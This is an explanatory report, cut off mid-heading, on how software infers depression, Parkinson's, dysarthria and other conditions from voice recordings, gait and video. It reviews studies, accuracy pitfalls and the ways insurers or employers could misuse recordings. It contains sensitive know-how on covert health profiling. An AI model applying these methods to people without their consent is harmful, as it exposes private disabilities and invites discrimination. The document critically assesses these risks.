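# Inferring disability and health conditions from voice, gait and home video: evidence, law and protections

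## From a recording to a guess about someone's health

Health inference means guessing at a person's illness, impairment or disability from data that does not state it. Recordings of speech, walking and home life are useful for this because many conditions change how people talk and move. Doctors have always listened and watched for such changes. Software can now do something similar with recordings that people made, or allowed, for other reasons, such as phone calls, holiday videos and commands to a smart speaker. Three questions need separate answers: whether software can detect a given condition, whether anyone is doing so without the person's agreement, and whether law or technology prevents it.

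### One set of phone calls

Between January 2019 and January 2023, members of a health plan talked by phone with case managers at Highmark Health, an insurer and care provider in Pittsburgh. The members agreed to have these calls recorded "for quality and training purposes". Highmark later passed more than 2,000 of the recordings to Ellipsis Health, a technology company in San Francisco, which scored each member for depression. Karlin, Henry and colleagues reported the results in June 2025 in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*.

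The recordings held both voices on a single audio channel, so software first had to identify which stretches belonged to the member. A commercial service transcribed the speech, and further software deleted names and other identifying details. During every call the case manager had read out the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on which people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression. Annotators found that passage in each transcript, and the team cut it from the text and masked it with white noise in the audio so that the software could not base its guess on the member's answers.

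Two models then analyzed what remained, one using the sound of the member's voice and the other using the words. The Ellipsis sound model learns its own features from the raw signal, whereas many older systems begin by calculating preset features such as pitch and loudness. Both models were trained on other recordings whose speakers had answered the same questionnaire, so they learned to predict what people report about themselves, which is close to a psychiatrist's diagnosis but not the same.

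A weighted mix of the two outputs gave each member a predicted score from 0 to 24 (the researchers left out the question about suicidal thoughts). On 671 calls whose true scores the vendor did not yet have, the predictions were off by about four points on average. Each severity band, such as "mild" or "moderate", spans five points.

The last step is to decide whether to act on the score. Clinicians usually treat a score of 10 as the threshold for further care, and Karlin and colleagues see the software as a triage tool, to be followed by a clinician's judgement. Nobody acted on the scores in this project because the calls were already over. By 2022, hospitals and insurers were installing similar software on live calls to refer callers for help, with patients' explicit permission, according to Axios' *"Voice biomarker" tech analyzes your voice for signs of depression* (2022).

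The Highmark members gave no such permission for a depression score. A review board classified the project as quality improvement and exempted it from ongoing oversight. Karlin and colleagues write that future uses should require explicit informed consent. Four of the seven authors work for Highmark and three for Ellipsis.

Video goes through much the same steps. Pose estimation software locates hips, knees and other joints in each frame, and the labels come from clinical ratings. *More Motion Is Not Always Better Motion* (2026), for instance, draws on a collection in which 2,950 recorded walks are rated for the severity of Parkinson's disease.

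### Whose voice, and what condition

Identifying whose voice, walk or body a recording shows is a different task from inferring that person's health. *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) describes software that identifies people on prison phone calls and need not produce any guess about their health. By contrast, the Ellipsis models scored members for depression after other software had deleted their names. The word "biometric" makes the two tasks easy to confuse, because many laws reserve it for data that can identify someone.

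The voice signals used to recognise a speaker overlap with those used to detect depression. Speaker-recognition software turns a voice into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for two recordings of the same person. In *Manifestation of depression in speech*, Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023) took embeddings from models trained without any information about diagnoses and trained a second model to detect depression from them. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its hit rates on depressed and healthy speakers, was 63% on one dataset and 57% on another, where guessing gives 50%. Adding conventional acoustic features raised these figures to 66% and 64%. Among 65 people recorded on several dates, changes in the severity of depression also affected how well software recognised the speaker. At these accuracies, a voiceprint that a bank keeps to verify a customer carries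 only a little information about the customer's mood.

Removing a person's name or face from a recording therefore does little to hide a health condition. For *A Gait Foundation Model Predicts Multi-System Health Phenotypes from 3D Skeletal Motion*, Gabet, Kohn and colleagues (2026) used one depth camera to record 3,414 adults doing five set tasks, such as walking on a treadmill and standing up from a chair. The researchers kept only the positions of the joints, in effect a moving stick figure. A model used these positions to predict 1,980 of 3,210 health measures better than chance. Movement data improved the prediction of depression in both sexes, even after the researchers accounted for age, height, weight and abdominal fat.

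In a sample of thousands, even weak links can beat chance, and many of the 1,980 links are weak. The participants were also generally healthy, mostly Ashkenazi Jewish adults in Israel, filmed with more capable equipment than most cameras. Gabet and colleagues say the method still needs a prospective trial in clinics. However, the result is hard to dismiss as evidence about anonymity. The stick figures held a personal signature that stayed stable from one visit to the next, so removing the face may also fail to hide who the person is. *A Survey of Artificial Intelligence in Gait-Based Neurodegenerative Disease Diagnosis* (2024) likewise treats skeleton data as revealing both identity and disease.

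Some privacy methods deliberately preserve signs of a health condition in the recording. Rahman, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario of Use Scheme*, tried to disguise speakers' gender while keeping their recordings usable for detecting Parkinson's disease. That suits a clinic but would not help a speaker who wants to keep the Parkinson's private.

### Who can obtain a recording

*Privacy in Speech Technology* (Bäckström, 2023), a tutorial by a speech researcher at Aalto University in Finland, gives the broadest account of the risks. Bäckström separates the information a speaker means to send from the "side information" that travels with it. In a spoken order to turn on the lights, the order is the message, and the speaker's age, mood and hoarse throat are side information. Speakers can choose their words, but according to Bäckström they cannot control their bodily health at will and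 can control their psychological health only in part.

The table below lists who might hold a recording and what they could do with it. Most of it follows Bäckström's paper, but the entry on employers and the mention of former partners come from an interview in Aalto University's *Your voice gives away valuable personal information*.

| Who | How they come to have the recording | What they could do |
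|---|---|---|
| Device maker | A smart speaker mistakes another sound for its wake word, or the company collects speech to train its models | Keep and analyse any talk near the device |
| App or online service | The user sends speech to get a service | Look for health problems, target advertising, pass data to third parties |
| Insurer | It records its own calls | Raise premiums on signs of depression or other illness |
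| Employer | It holds recordings of staff or job candidates | Screen out candidates, or use the information against employees |
| Other users | They share a device or a chat room, or are former partners | Stalk, harass or blackmail |
| Anyone online | The speaker has posted or broadcast the recording | Examine a public figure's health, or match a voice on a work site to one in a support group |

Attackers also differ in how they pick their victims. Some have a motive to target a particular person, often a famous one whose speeches are easy to find, while opportunists run the same analysis on everyone in a large pool, mostly ordinary people. Leaks can also be accidental, as when a device misinterprets an utterance and sends a private conversation to the wrong place. People other than the device's user can be harmed too. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*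 (2026), a study of voice devices with older adults, notes that what one person discloses can reveal information about others.

Bäckström offers these as examples of what could happen, not as evidence that any insurer has raised a premium because of someone's voice. In the Aalto interview, Bäckström calls the technology "not quite there yet", though the Highmark project suggests that it is fairly close for depression. One harm on the list can occur even if the analysis is worthless or nobody is running it, because people who believe that someone is monitoring them may suffer psychologically and hold back what they say.

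### How often the guess is right

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Neither number answers what a flagged person would most like to know, namely how likely the flag is to be right. That also depends on the base rate, the share of the tested population who have the condition. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and base rate $b$,

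$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}.$$

Statisticians call this the positive predictive value. As *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains, sensitivity and specificity stay fairly stable for a given test, while the predictive value moves with the base rate. Take 10,000 people and a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity:

| Base rate | People with the condition | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
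|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 1,980 | 3.9% (80 of 2,060) |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50% (1,600 of 3,200) |

Both rows use the same test. In the first row, healthy people outnumber sick people 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the healthy produces far more false flags than correct ones.

Real voice tools come near these figures. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) studied more than 14,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The tool had 71% sensitivity and 74% specificity for moderate to severe depression, and left a further 20% of cases as uncertain. The Ellipsis models reached 72% sensitivity and 72% specificity at the usual threshold.

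The Highmark callers were an unusual group, however. Most were talking to mental health case managers, and 379 of the 671 in the final test scored 10 or more on the questionnaire. At that base rate, about 77% of flags would be right. *Detecting Anxiety and Depression from Phone Conversations using x-vectors* (Kwon, Hossain and colleagues, 2022) used calls collected with consent from customers of a telehealth company, most of whom had rung about a bill. Only 37 of those 295 callers reached the same cutoff. With about two minutes of audio per call, the model, built on features designed for recognising speakers, had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 50%, which makes about 17% of its flags right. The weaker model explains part of that gap, but a test with the Ellipsis accuracy would still be right in only about 27% of its flags on the billing callers. Anyone who applies an accuracy figure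 from a clinic to the general public ignores the same difference in base rates on a larger scale.

Many papers instead report the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Ellipsis models had an AUC of 0.81. Because the AUC covers every possible threshold, two tests with the same AUC can perform quite differently at a given threshold, as *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* shows. A model that does poorly on average across a population may also give nearly certain results for a few people in it, and *VoxGuard* (2025), a paper on measuring voice privacy, argues that even a few reliable breaches can amount to a violation.

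### What a weak score is good for

A test that is wrong about 96% of the people it flags can still be useful for setting prices. In the 1% example, 3.9% of flagged people have the condition, against 0.25% of everyone else, so a flagged person is about fifteen times as likely to be ill. Suppose the illness adds $10,000 a year to a person's medical claims. An insurer should expect about $390 in extra claims per flagged customer and $25 per unflagged one. It could break even by raising premiums by those amounts, but the 1,980 healthy people who were flagged would each pay about $390 more a year because of an illness they don't have.

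Health insurance already uses scores that predict individuals' costs poorly. Medicare, the US public programme mainly for older people, pays private plans a monthly amount for each member, adjusted by a score for expected costs (MedPAC, *Improving the accuracy of Medicare Advantage payments*, 2022). MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, noted in 2014 that costs vary widely among people in the same condition category, so the programme overpays for some and underpays for others. These payments go to insurers, don't set anyone's premium and don't involve voice analysis, but they show that a large payer can tolerate large errors about individuals. MedPAC also noted that this variation gives plans more opportunity to gain from favourable selection, which means enrolling people who cost less than the payment for them. A plan that can gain this way has a reason to want any further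 signal of health, even a weak one.

Weak scores are also tolerable in screening because a second step can catch the errors. If a nurse rings every flagged patient, a false flag leads only to an unnecessary phone call. An employer that quietly drops flagged candidates has no second step. The candidates do not learn why they were rejected, so they cannot correct the mistake, and the employer never finds out that it made one.

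False flags may also affect women and men unequally. In the study by Mazur and colleagues, women made up 77.6% of the people the tool wrongly flagged and 66.2% of those it wrongly cleared. That pattern would fit a tool that is more likely to flag women, but confirming this would require the error rate within each sex.

### Why disability is a special case

Some disabilities are obvious without any software, as when someone uses a wheelchair or has slurred speech after a stroke. Others, such as epilepsy, depression or early Parkinson's disease, can go unnoticed for years, and people choose whom to tell. Someone may tell a partner and a doctor but not a manager.

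Research on voice analysis tends to treat a person's choice to withhold symptoms as measurement error. *Estimating Depressive Symptom Class from Voice* notes that patients may answer a questionnaire incorrectly to protect their salary or career, and gives this as a reason to look for objective signs. Karlin and colleagues examined 42 calls in which the software's rating and the member's own answers differed by at least two severity bands. Licensed therapists who listened without knowing either score agreed with the software twice as often as with the member. Detecting symptoms this way could lead to treatment for a patient who has played down serious symptoms, but it also means that deciding not to tell the insurer no longer protects a member.

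Software also lets more people make the guess. Noticing early signs of illness in a stranger's voice takes training and time, and a clinician has to be listening. A program needs neither a clinician nor a live conversation. Highmark's recordings went back as far as 2019, and a single system scored all 2,007 that the study kept. This matters even for a disability that anyone present can see, because a program could go through an archive and list everyone in it with the same impairment.

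People with disabilities may also face more wrong guesses. Karlin and colleagues checked their model's accuracy by age, sex, type of call and neighbourhood disadvantage, but not for members with speech or hearing impairments. If someone speaks slowly because of cerebral palsy, their depression score might reflect the cerebral palsy, and those checks would not reveal it.

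## What clinical studies can detect in the voice

Slow speech can result from depression, cerebral palsy or a bad night's sleep. A program that infers illness from a recording has to distinguish between such causes, and its accuracy depends largely on how directly the condition affects speech.

### Three stages of speaking

*Responsible development of clinical speech AI* (Berisha and Liss, 2024) divides speaking into three stages. In conceptualisation, the speaker forms an idea and the intention to say it. In formulation, the speaker picks words, puts them in order and plans their sounds. In articulation, the lungs push out air, the vocal folds in the throat vibrate and turn it into sound, and the tongue, lips and jaw shape that sound into speech.

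| Stage | Conditions that disturb it | Typical signs | How often doctors get the diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualisation | Depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia | Slow or rushed speech, flat melody, unusually little or much talk, incoherence in psychosis | Hard to establish, because no biological test settles it |
| Formulation | Alzheimer's disease, and strokes that cause aphasia (loss of language) | Trouble finding words, vague vocabulary, repetition, long pauses | About 40% for Alzheimer's, 5–31% for acute stroke |
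| Articulation | Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease, growths on the vocal folds, cleft palate | Breathy or strained voice, monotone, imprecise consonants, nasal sound | 25–50% for early Parkinson's, almost never for a cleft palate |

A growth on a vocal fold changes the fold's mass and stiffness, and physical models of the throat can predict how that changes the sound. Depression affects the voice only through mood, energy and thought, and tiredness or anxiety can produce the same changes. Berisha and Liss therefore doubt that speech alone will ever diagnose depression with high accuracy. Other researchers have proposed detecting diabetes and coronary artery disease from speech, but Berisha and Liss know of no substantial evidence that either disease changes speech in a way specific enough to identify it. A single disease can also affect more than one stage of speech production. Huntington's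 disease impairs muscle control, which disturbs articulation, and any changes it causes in thinking or personality can disturb the other two stages.

The error rates in the last column matter because developers train and test software on doctors' diagnoses. If a quarter of the "Parkinson's" recordings in a dataset come from people who have something else, a model that matches the diagnoses perfectly will repeat the doctors' mistakes. The test score of a model that outperforms the doctors will understate its accuracy, because its correct answers will count as errors wherever the diagnosis was wrong.

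### Turning a voice into numbers

Older systems measure properties of speech that a clinician would recognise. Jitter is the variation in duration from one vocal fold vibration to the next, and shimmer is the variation in strength. Pause rate is the number of silent gaps per minute of speech. Pitch range is the distance between a speaker's lowest and highest pitch.

To measure jitter, a clinician might ask someone to hold the vowel "aah". Suppose four successive cycles last 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0 milliseconds. The changes between neighbouring cycles are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 milliseconds, so

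$$\text{jitter} = \frac{(0.1+0.2+0.1)/3}{(5.0+5.1+4.9+5.0)/4} = \frac{0.133}{5.0} \approx 2.7\%.$$

A real measurement would use far more cycles, since a voice at this pitch produces 200 a second. Researchers usually measure pitch range in semitones, the steps between neighbouring piano keys. A voice that moves between 100 and 150 vibrations a second covers $12\log_2(150/100) \approx 7$ semitones, and a monotonous speaker covers fewer.

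Jitter and shimmer reflect how the vocal folds vibrate, whatever the speaker is saying. Pause rate can only be measured in connected speech and is more useful for conditions that make words hard to find.

Newer systems use learned representations instead. A neural network called an encoder is first trained on a huge amount of ordinary audio without health labels. In one common method, the network learns to predict short stretches of each recording that have been hidden from it. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, learned instead by transcribing about five million hours of audio. Either task trains a network to detect fine detail in how people sound, and some of that detail changes with illness. The encoder turns each recording into an embedding, a long list of numbers like the ones that speaker-recognition software uses. Researchers then need to train only a small classifier to identify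 which embeddings come from patients.

### A common test for twelve encoders

*SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, June 2026) tested 12 encoders on the same 27 tasks, using 12 existing datasets. Most tasks involve predicting a condition, its symptoms or its severity, and four involve identifying the emotion in actors' speech. The researchers froze each encoder, leaving it as published, and trained a single linear layer on top, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The table gives the highest score any encoder achieved on each task, where an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

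| Condition | Best AUC | People tested | What the speakers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.65 | 56 | Answered an animated interviewer |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.75 | 46 | Described a picture |
| COVID-19 | 0.79 | 418 | Counted from 1 to 20 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.82 | 37, about seven at a time | Read aloud with a phone held to the ear |
| Dysarthria (TORGO dataset) | 0.91 | 15, three at a time | Read words and sentences |
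| Voice disorders | 0.93 | 142 | Read aloud |
| Aphasia | 0.97 | 42 | Retold Cinderella and described pictures |
| Dysarthria (UASpeech dataset) | 0.99 | 28, about six at a time | Read single words |

The test groups are small, so most of these figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 0.82 for depression, from 0.59 to 0.89 for Alzheimer's and from 0.92 to 1.00 for aphasia. The Parkinson's and dysarthria datasets were too small to set aside a separate test group, so Bhalla and colleagues tested on a different few speakers in each of five rounds and averaged the results.

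Picking the best of 12 encoders also inflates the result. The interval for depression implies a standard error of about 0.09. With that much error, the top score among 12 encoders guessing independently at random would average about 0.65, the same as the best score here. The 12 encoders were tested on the same 56 people, so their errors were not independent and chance would have raised the top score somewhat less. Even so, this test gives almost no evidence that any of the encoders detected depression.

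Scores are highest for conditions that people can often hear for themselves, and lower for depression, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, which people can conceal for a time. A listener will usually notice aphasia or marked dysarthria within a minute or so, and many voice disorders cause obvious hoarseness. Software could still pick these speakers out of a large archive, but it would not reveal a condition they had kept private.

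This work does not require large resources. Computing all the embeddings took Bhalla and colleagues about 288 hours on graphics processors, and running all the classifiers took about 20 more. The encoders are public, and anyone can download the Parkinson's recordings, the COVID-19 recordings and one of the two dysarthria datasets in the table.

### Trying a classifier on someone else's recordings

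An insurer or employer would rarely have recordings that match those in a clinical dataset. Bhalla and colleagues came closer to that situation by training classifiers on one dataset and testing them on another without adjustment. They again reported results for the best of the 12 encoders.

A classifier trained to detect Alzheimer's separated people with aphasia from healthy speakers with an AUC of 0.94. That is impressively robust, but it also means the classifier responds to disturbed language in general and would misdiagnose many people with aphasia. A classifier trained on aphasia had an AUC of 0.74 when tested on Alzheimer's. Classifiers for respiratory illness transferred worst, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.69 on each other's datasets.

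For depression, classifiers trained on actors' performances of emotions did better than those trained directly on depression data. They scored 0.74 and 0.75 on all 275 people in the depression dataset, with confidence intervals that start at 0.67 and 0.68. Scores that far above 0.5 are unlikely to be due to chance in a group this size. Bhalla and colleagues mostly credit the amount of training data, since there were thousands of emotion recordings but only 163 people in the depression training set. The result suggests that the sound of a voice carries some information about depression, and that the direct test included too few people to detect it.

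### Better models and larger groups

A developer with data from more patients could improve on a frozen encoder with a linear layer by adjusting the encoder itself and by analysing the speaker's words as well. More data alone would probably help. When Bhalla and colleagues increased the Parkinson's training data from an eighth of the available recordings to all of them, the score of one encoder, WavLM, rose from 0.56 to 0.81. The full set of recordings came from only about 30 people.

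The commercial depression models from Ellipsis do clearly better than the baseline, with an AUC of 0.81 on the Highmark calls.

Academic groups have also reported better figures, from studies of fewer people. In *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment*, Chen and Hirschberg (2026) used clinicians' ratings of voices to adjust a general model that accepts sound and answers in text. The adjusted model scored each speaker from 1 to 5 on traits such as slow tempo and reduced variation in pitch. A simple classifier using only these scores was right about depression for 86% of 116 speakers, 64 of whom had a diagnosis. An older system was right for 84% on the same recordings, a difference of about three people. Slow tempo and flat pitch contributed most to the correct answers, but some of the speakers without depression had both.

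Language is a further obstacle. In *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested models for Alzheimer's, depression and autism on 13 datasets in five languages. The models did fairly well when the training and test recordings shared a language and a speaking task, and noticeably worse when either changed. The Alzheimer's score of 0.75 in the table above comes from a demanding test, because the classifier was trained on English speakers and tested on Greek speakers.

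In a recent study, *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues found no usable signal in recordings from Bridge2AI, a dataset of 833 people recruited at specialist clinics across the United States. About 770 had answered a depression questionnaire, and roughly 100 of them scored above the cutoff. The researchers judged their models by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. Their best simple classifier for depression scored 0.08. Another was right about 78% of people but found only 14% of those with depression. A program that always answered "not depressed" would have been right more often, because 87% of the group did not have depression.

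By the same measure, the commercial tool that Mazur and colleagues studied scores 0.45. The two findings are compatible because the simple classifiers used only 11 conventional measurements, such as jitter and speaking rate, and none had a correlation with depression stronger than 0.08 in either direction. Sha and colleagues also tried models that follow the voice over time, with no more success, but they did not use the words people said or an encoder trained on large amounts of speech. Their result is good evidence that a handful of standard acoustic features will not reveal depression in a varied group of strangers, but much weaker evidence about what a company with thousands of labelled calls could detect.

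### Why published accuracy is often too high

Published studies of detecting dementia from speech tend to report lower accuracy when their samples are larger, although more training data should make a model better, or at least no worse. In *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?* (2022), Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues collected 77 studies on distinguishing people with dementia or milder cognitive problems from healthy speakers, and extracted 59 classifiers with a usable sample size and accuracy. Reported accuracy fell by four percentage points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of sample size. If that is the natural logarithm, the usual default in statistical software, their equation predicts 86% accuracy for Alzheimer's in a study of 50 people and 77% in a study of 500.

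Berisha and colleagues blame overfitting, in which researchers tune a model repeatedly on the same few recordings until it fits the quirks of those recordings, and selective publication, in which teams that happen to get a high figure are more likely to publish it. A small test group makes both problems worse because its results vary more by chance.

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, turned this explanation into a formula. The accuracy that a team observes with $n$ people is

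$$y_n = A + \alpha n^{\beta} + w_n,$$

where $A$ is the best accuracy that unlimited data would allow and $\alpha n^{\beta}$ is a negative term that shrinks as data accumulates. The last term, $w_n$, is random error. Its average is above zero because of overfitting, and both its average and its spread shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Teams publish only if $y_n$ clears some threshold.

In one of their simulations, true accuracy rises by five points as the sample grows from 50 to 1,000 people, while average published accuracy falls by four. With 50 people, the true accuracy is 72%. Overfitting raises the average observed accuracy to 78%, and if only teams that observe more than 80% publish, the average published accuracy is 85%. With 1,000 people, the true accuracy is 77% and the average published accuracy is 81%. The 80% threshold is an illustration; the other values are theirs.

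Sha and colleagues re-examined 25 studies of depression and found a cruder error. In 12 of them, recordings of the same person were, or probably were, in both the training and the test data. A model can then identify the speaker and reproduce the label from training. Sha and colleagues ran a simple classifier 50 times with speakers kept apart and 50 times with speakers mixed. Mixing raised its sensitivity from 42% to 60%. Even without this error, accuracy ranged from 50% to 76% depending on the random number that started each run, and only one of the 25 studies had averaged its results over several runs. Twenty of the studies had also used the same collection of 189 interviews, an earlier version of the depression dataset that Bhalla and colleagues used, so their agreement is weak evidence.

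A model can also work for some speakers and fail for others, which an average can hide. *The order in speech disorder* (2025), a review of machine learning for clinical speech, reports that several studies found different accuracy for men and women, and that most did not discuss it. Goria, Polle and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Confounding Biases*, likewise list reliance on a single overall figure among the reasons published performance misleads.

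### Detecting dysarthria from silence

Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, examined the two dysarthria datasets in the table above. They used software to separate the speech in each recording from the gaps without speech, then trained seven types of classifier on each. On UASpeech, one standard classifier identified dysarthria with 81% accuracy from the speech and 100% accuracy from the gaps. On TORGO, another was 71% accurate on the speech and 100% accurate on the gaps.

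Background noise explains this result. In both datasets, the recordings of people with dysarthria are noisier than those of the healthy speakers. In UASpeech the difference averages 11 decibels, so a program can sort the speakers by background noise. Some speech may remain in the supposed gaps, since alignment software makes more mistakes with unclear speakers, but those fragments should not be more informative than the speech itself.

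This makes the scores of 0.91 and 0.99 hard to interpret. Schu and colleagues found that one frozen encoder, wav2vec 2.0, did little better than chance on the gaps, and they suggest that training on large amounts of noisy speech made it less sensitive to noise. Bhalla and colleagues froze all their encoders, added artificial noise during training and used microphones close to the speaker's mouth. Each of these choices may have reduced the problem, but the team did not repeat the test on the gaps. A classifier trained on TORGO scored 0.92 on UASpeech, but this does not settle the question. Patients' recordings are noisier in both datasets, so a classifier that had learned only to detect noise would also have worked on UASpeech.

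Software can surely detect dysarthria, since therapists detect it by ear. But these datasets cannot show how accurately it would do so if everyone were recorded with the same microphone in the same room.

### The COVID-19 recordings

A model can mistake a confound, some other difference between patients and controls, for the illness. The most thorough check for this comes from the pandemic. By July 2022, researchers had published 93 papers suggesting that software could detect COVID-19 from coughs, breathing or speech, and 44 of them reported scores above 0.90. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, then tested the idea for the British government. They fixed their analysis plan in advance and studied 67,842 volunteers with laboratory test results, 23,514 of them positive.

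The best model initially reached an AUC of 0.846 when detecting infection from a spoken sentence. But most volunteers had taken a test because they felt ill, so symptoms and infection were much more strongly correlated among them (0.66) than in a random sample of the public with 2% infected (about 0.15). A model could therefore score well just by detecting that someone sounded ill.

Coppock and colleagues removed this advantage by matching. For each combination of age, gender and reported symptoms, they selected equal numbers of infected and uninfected people, so a reported cough was equally common in both groups. The AUC fell to 0.619 (confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644). Further checks suggested that part of the remaining performance above chance came from other differences, such as unreported symptoms or the recording environment.

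They also built a test group that resembled the general public during the pandemic. In that group, the audio model scored 0.733, and a model that used only age, gender and reported symptoms scored 0.757. Combining the two gave 0.787, a small gain for a health service that already uses a questionnaire.

That conclusion does not fully apply to covert inference. Doctors can ask about a cough, so they need to know whether the voice reveals the infection itself. An employer who has a recording but no questionnaire gets the 0.733, and has no reason to care whether it comes from the virus, the cough or the speaker's age. Symptoms and age are confounds in a diagnostic study, but they remain informative wherever sick people tend to cough or to be old. Laboratory background noise, by contrast, predicts nothing outside the laboratory, so a model that relied on it would make false guesses about real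 people.

### Early illness and long-established illness

People who have told nobody about a condition have the most to lose if it is accurately detected in its early stages, but most of the evidence concerns later stages. Bhalla and colleagues note that their datasets typically compare healthy people with people who have lived with a condition for years. The people with aphasia had survived a stroke, and those with dysarthria had cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. The Parkinson's dataset includes early and advanced cases, but all 16 patients already had a diagnosis.

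Accuracy drops when studies include milder illness. In the dementia studies that Berisha and colleagues collected, classifiers for other forms of cognitive impairment, including the mild kind that often precedes Alzheimer's, were nine percentage points less accurate than classifiers for Alzheimer's at the same sample size. Early Parkinson's is hard to tell from healthy speech, according to Berisha and Liss, and doctors' first diagnoses of it are right only 58% to 80% of the time. A researcher training an early detector therefore has to find slight differences in speech using unreliable diagnoses.

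Depression is the exception because the Highmark project and the benchmark's depression dataset both used questionnaires about recent symptoms, which could count people whom no doctor had diagnosed. The commercial tools' moderate accuracy therefore applies to people who may not have told anyone about their depression or may not have recognised it themselves.

Berisha and Liss see more promise in following one person over time than in diagnosing strangers from a single sample. Voices differ so much that a slow speaker may be healthy, but steady slowing in the same speaker over several years can be a sign of disease. The slowing would not show which disease, and they propose using it only as a prompt for further tests. This approach needs a long series of recordings, which few clinics have, but companies that record customer calls or collect smart speaker commands may already have one.

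## What clinical studies can detect in walking and movement

A camera can film someone walking from across a street, while a microphone usually has to be close to the speaker. Phones and watches also record their owners' movements all day. Studies of gait, the way a person walks, test how much these recordings reveal about health.

### How illness changes a walk

| Condition | Typical changes |
|---|---|
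| Parkinson's disease | Short, slow, shuffling steps, less arm swing, uneven timing |
| Stroke | Weakness on one side, so that one leg drags or swings outward and bears weight for less time |
| Multiple sclerosis | Stiffness, a dragging foot or wide, unsteady steps, depending on which nerves are damaged, and often worse after a few minutes |
| Cerebral palsy | Stiff muscles since early childhood, with walking on the toes, bent knees or legs that cross |
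| Arthritis of the hip or knee | Less time on the painful leg, shorter steps, a joint that barely bends |
| Frailty | Slow, short, cautious steps, with both feet on the ground for longer |

People with any of these conditions tend to walk slowly, so a low speed suggests a problem but doesn't identify it. A difference between the left and right sides is more specific, but it can come from a stroke, one arthritic knee, some forms of cerebral palsy or early Parkinson's.

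Most gait software calculates some version of four measures. Speed is distance divided by time. Step length is the distance from one heel to the other when the front foot lands. Asymmetry is the difference between the left and right sides divided by their average, so step times of 0.60 and 0.50 seconds give 0.10/0.55, or 18%. Stride-time variability is the standard deviation of stride times divided by their mean. A stride is two steps, from one landing of a foot to its next landing.

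Suppose four strides last 1.00, 1.10, 0.95 and 1.15 seconds. Their mean is 1.05 seconds, and

$$\text{variability} = \frac{1}{1.05}\sqrt{\frac{(-0.05)^2+0.05^2+(-0.10)^2+0.10^2}{4-1}} = \frac{0.0913}{1.05} \approx 8.7\%.$$

This calculation uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of strides. Dividing by four would give 7.5%, so four strides are too few for a dependable figure. Wang, Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy*, analysed recordings of five minutes' walking, with a median of 225 usable strides per person. A camera filming someone crossing a shop entrance captures only a few strides.

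### From a video or a watch to a classifier

Video analysis starts with pose estimation. In the Parkinson's recordings used in *Confidence Filtering in Video-Based Gait Assessment* (2026), software marks 17 points on the body in each frame and records each point's horizontal position, vertical position and a confidence score for that position. A 124-frame clip therefore becomes 6,324 numbers.

People look larger as they approach a camera, so researchers next remove the effect of distance. *ScoliDetect* (Chen, He and Cheung, 2026) places the midpoint of the hips at the origin in every frame and divides all positions by a measure of body size. Software can then find each step from the way the feet separate and come together. This gives step times in seconds, but step length only relative to body size, because the division discards real distances. Finally, researchers train a classifier on these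 measures.

*TokenSTFormer* (2026), another paper on the ScoliDetect system, calls the resulting map of movement "de-identified", although the map's purpose is to show signs of scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. Researchers also use this method for conditions that few people associate with walking. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Markerless Video-Based Gait Analysis for Motor Phenotyping in Individuals with Schizophrenia*, took 12 gait measures from phone videos of 100 people with schizophrenia and 35 without. Other systems give a neural network the walker's black-and-white silhouette instead of joint positions.

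The accelerometer in a phone or watch records acceleration in three directions many times a second. Each footstep jolts the body, and the intervals between jolts give the step and stride times. In *The Detection of Gait Events Based on Smartphones and Deep Learning* (2025), Xu, Yu and colleagues had 150 healthy people attach a phone to one thigh and used pressure sensors in their shoes as the reference.

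Walking is harder to measure from the wrist because the wrist turns and swings. *Real-world gait changes preceding Parkinson’s disease diagnosis* (Pelicioni, Waller and colleagues, 2026) used software called Watch Walk, which combines the signals from the three directions into a single measure of how strong the movement is. To measure regularity, it compares the signal with a copy of itself shifted by one step or one stride, and a closer match means a more regular walk. Machine-learning models help estimate speed, which the sensor does not measure directly. The software also infers what the hands are doing, such as swinging freely or holding something in front of the chest.

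### Parkinson's disease on a phone camera

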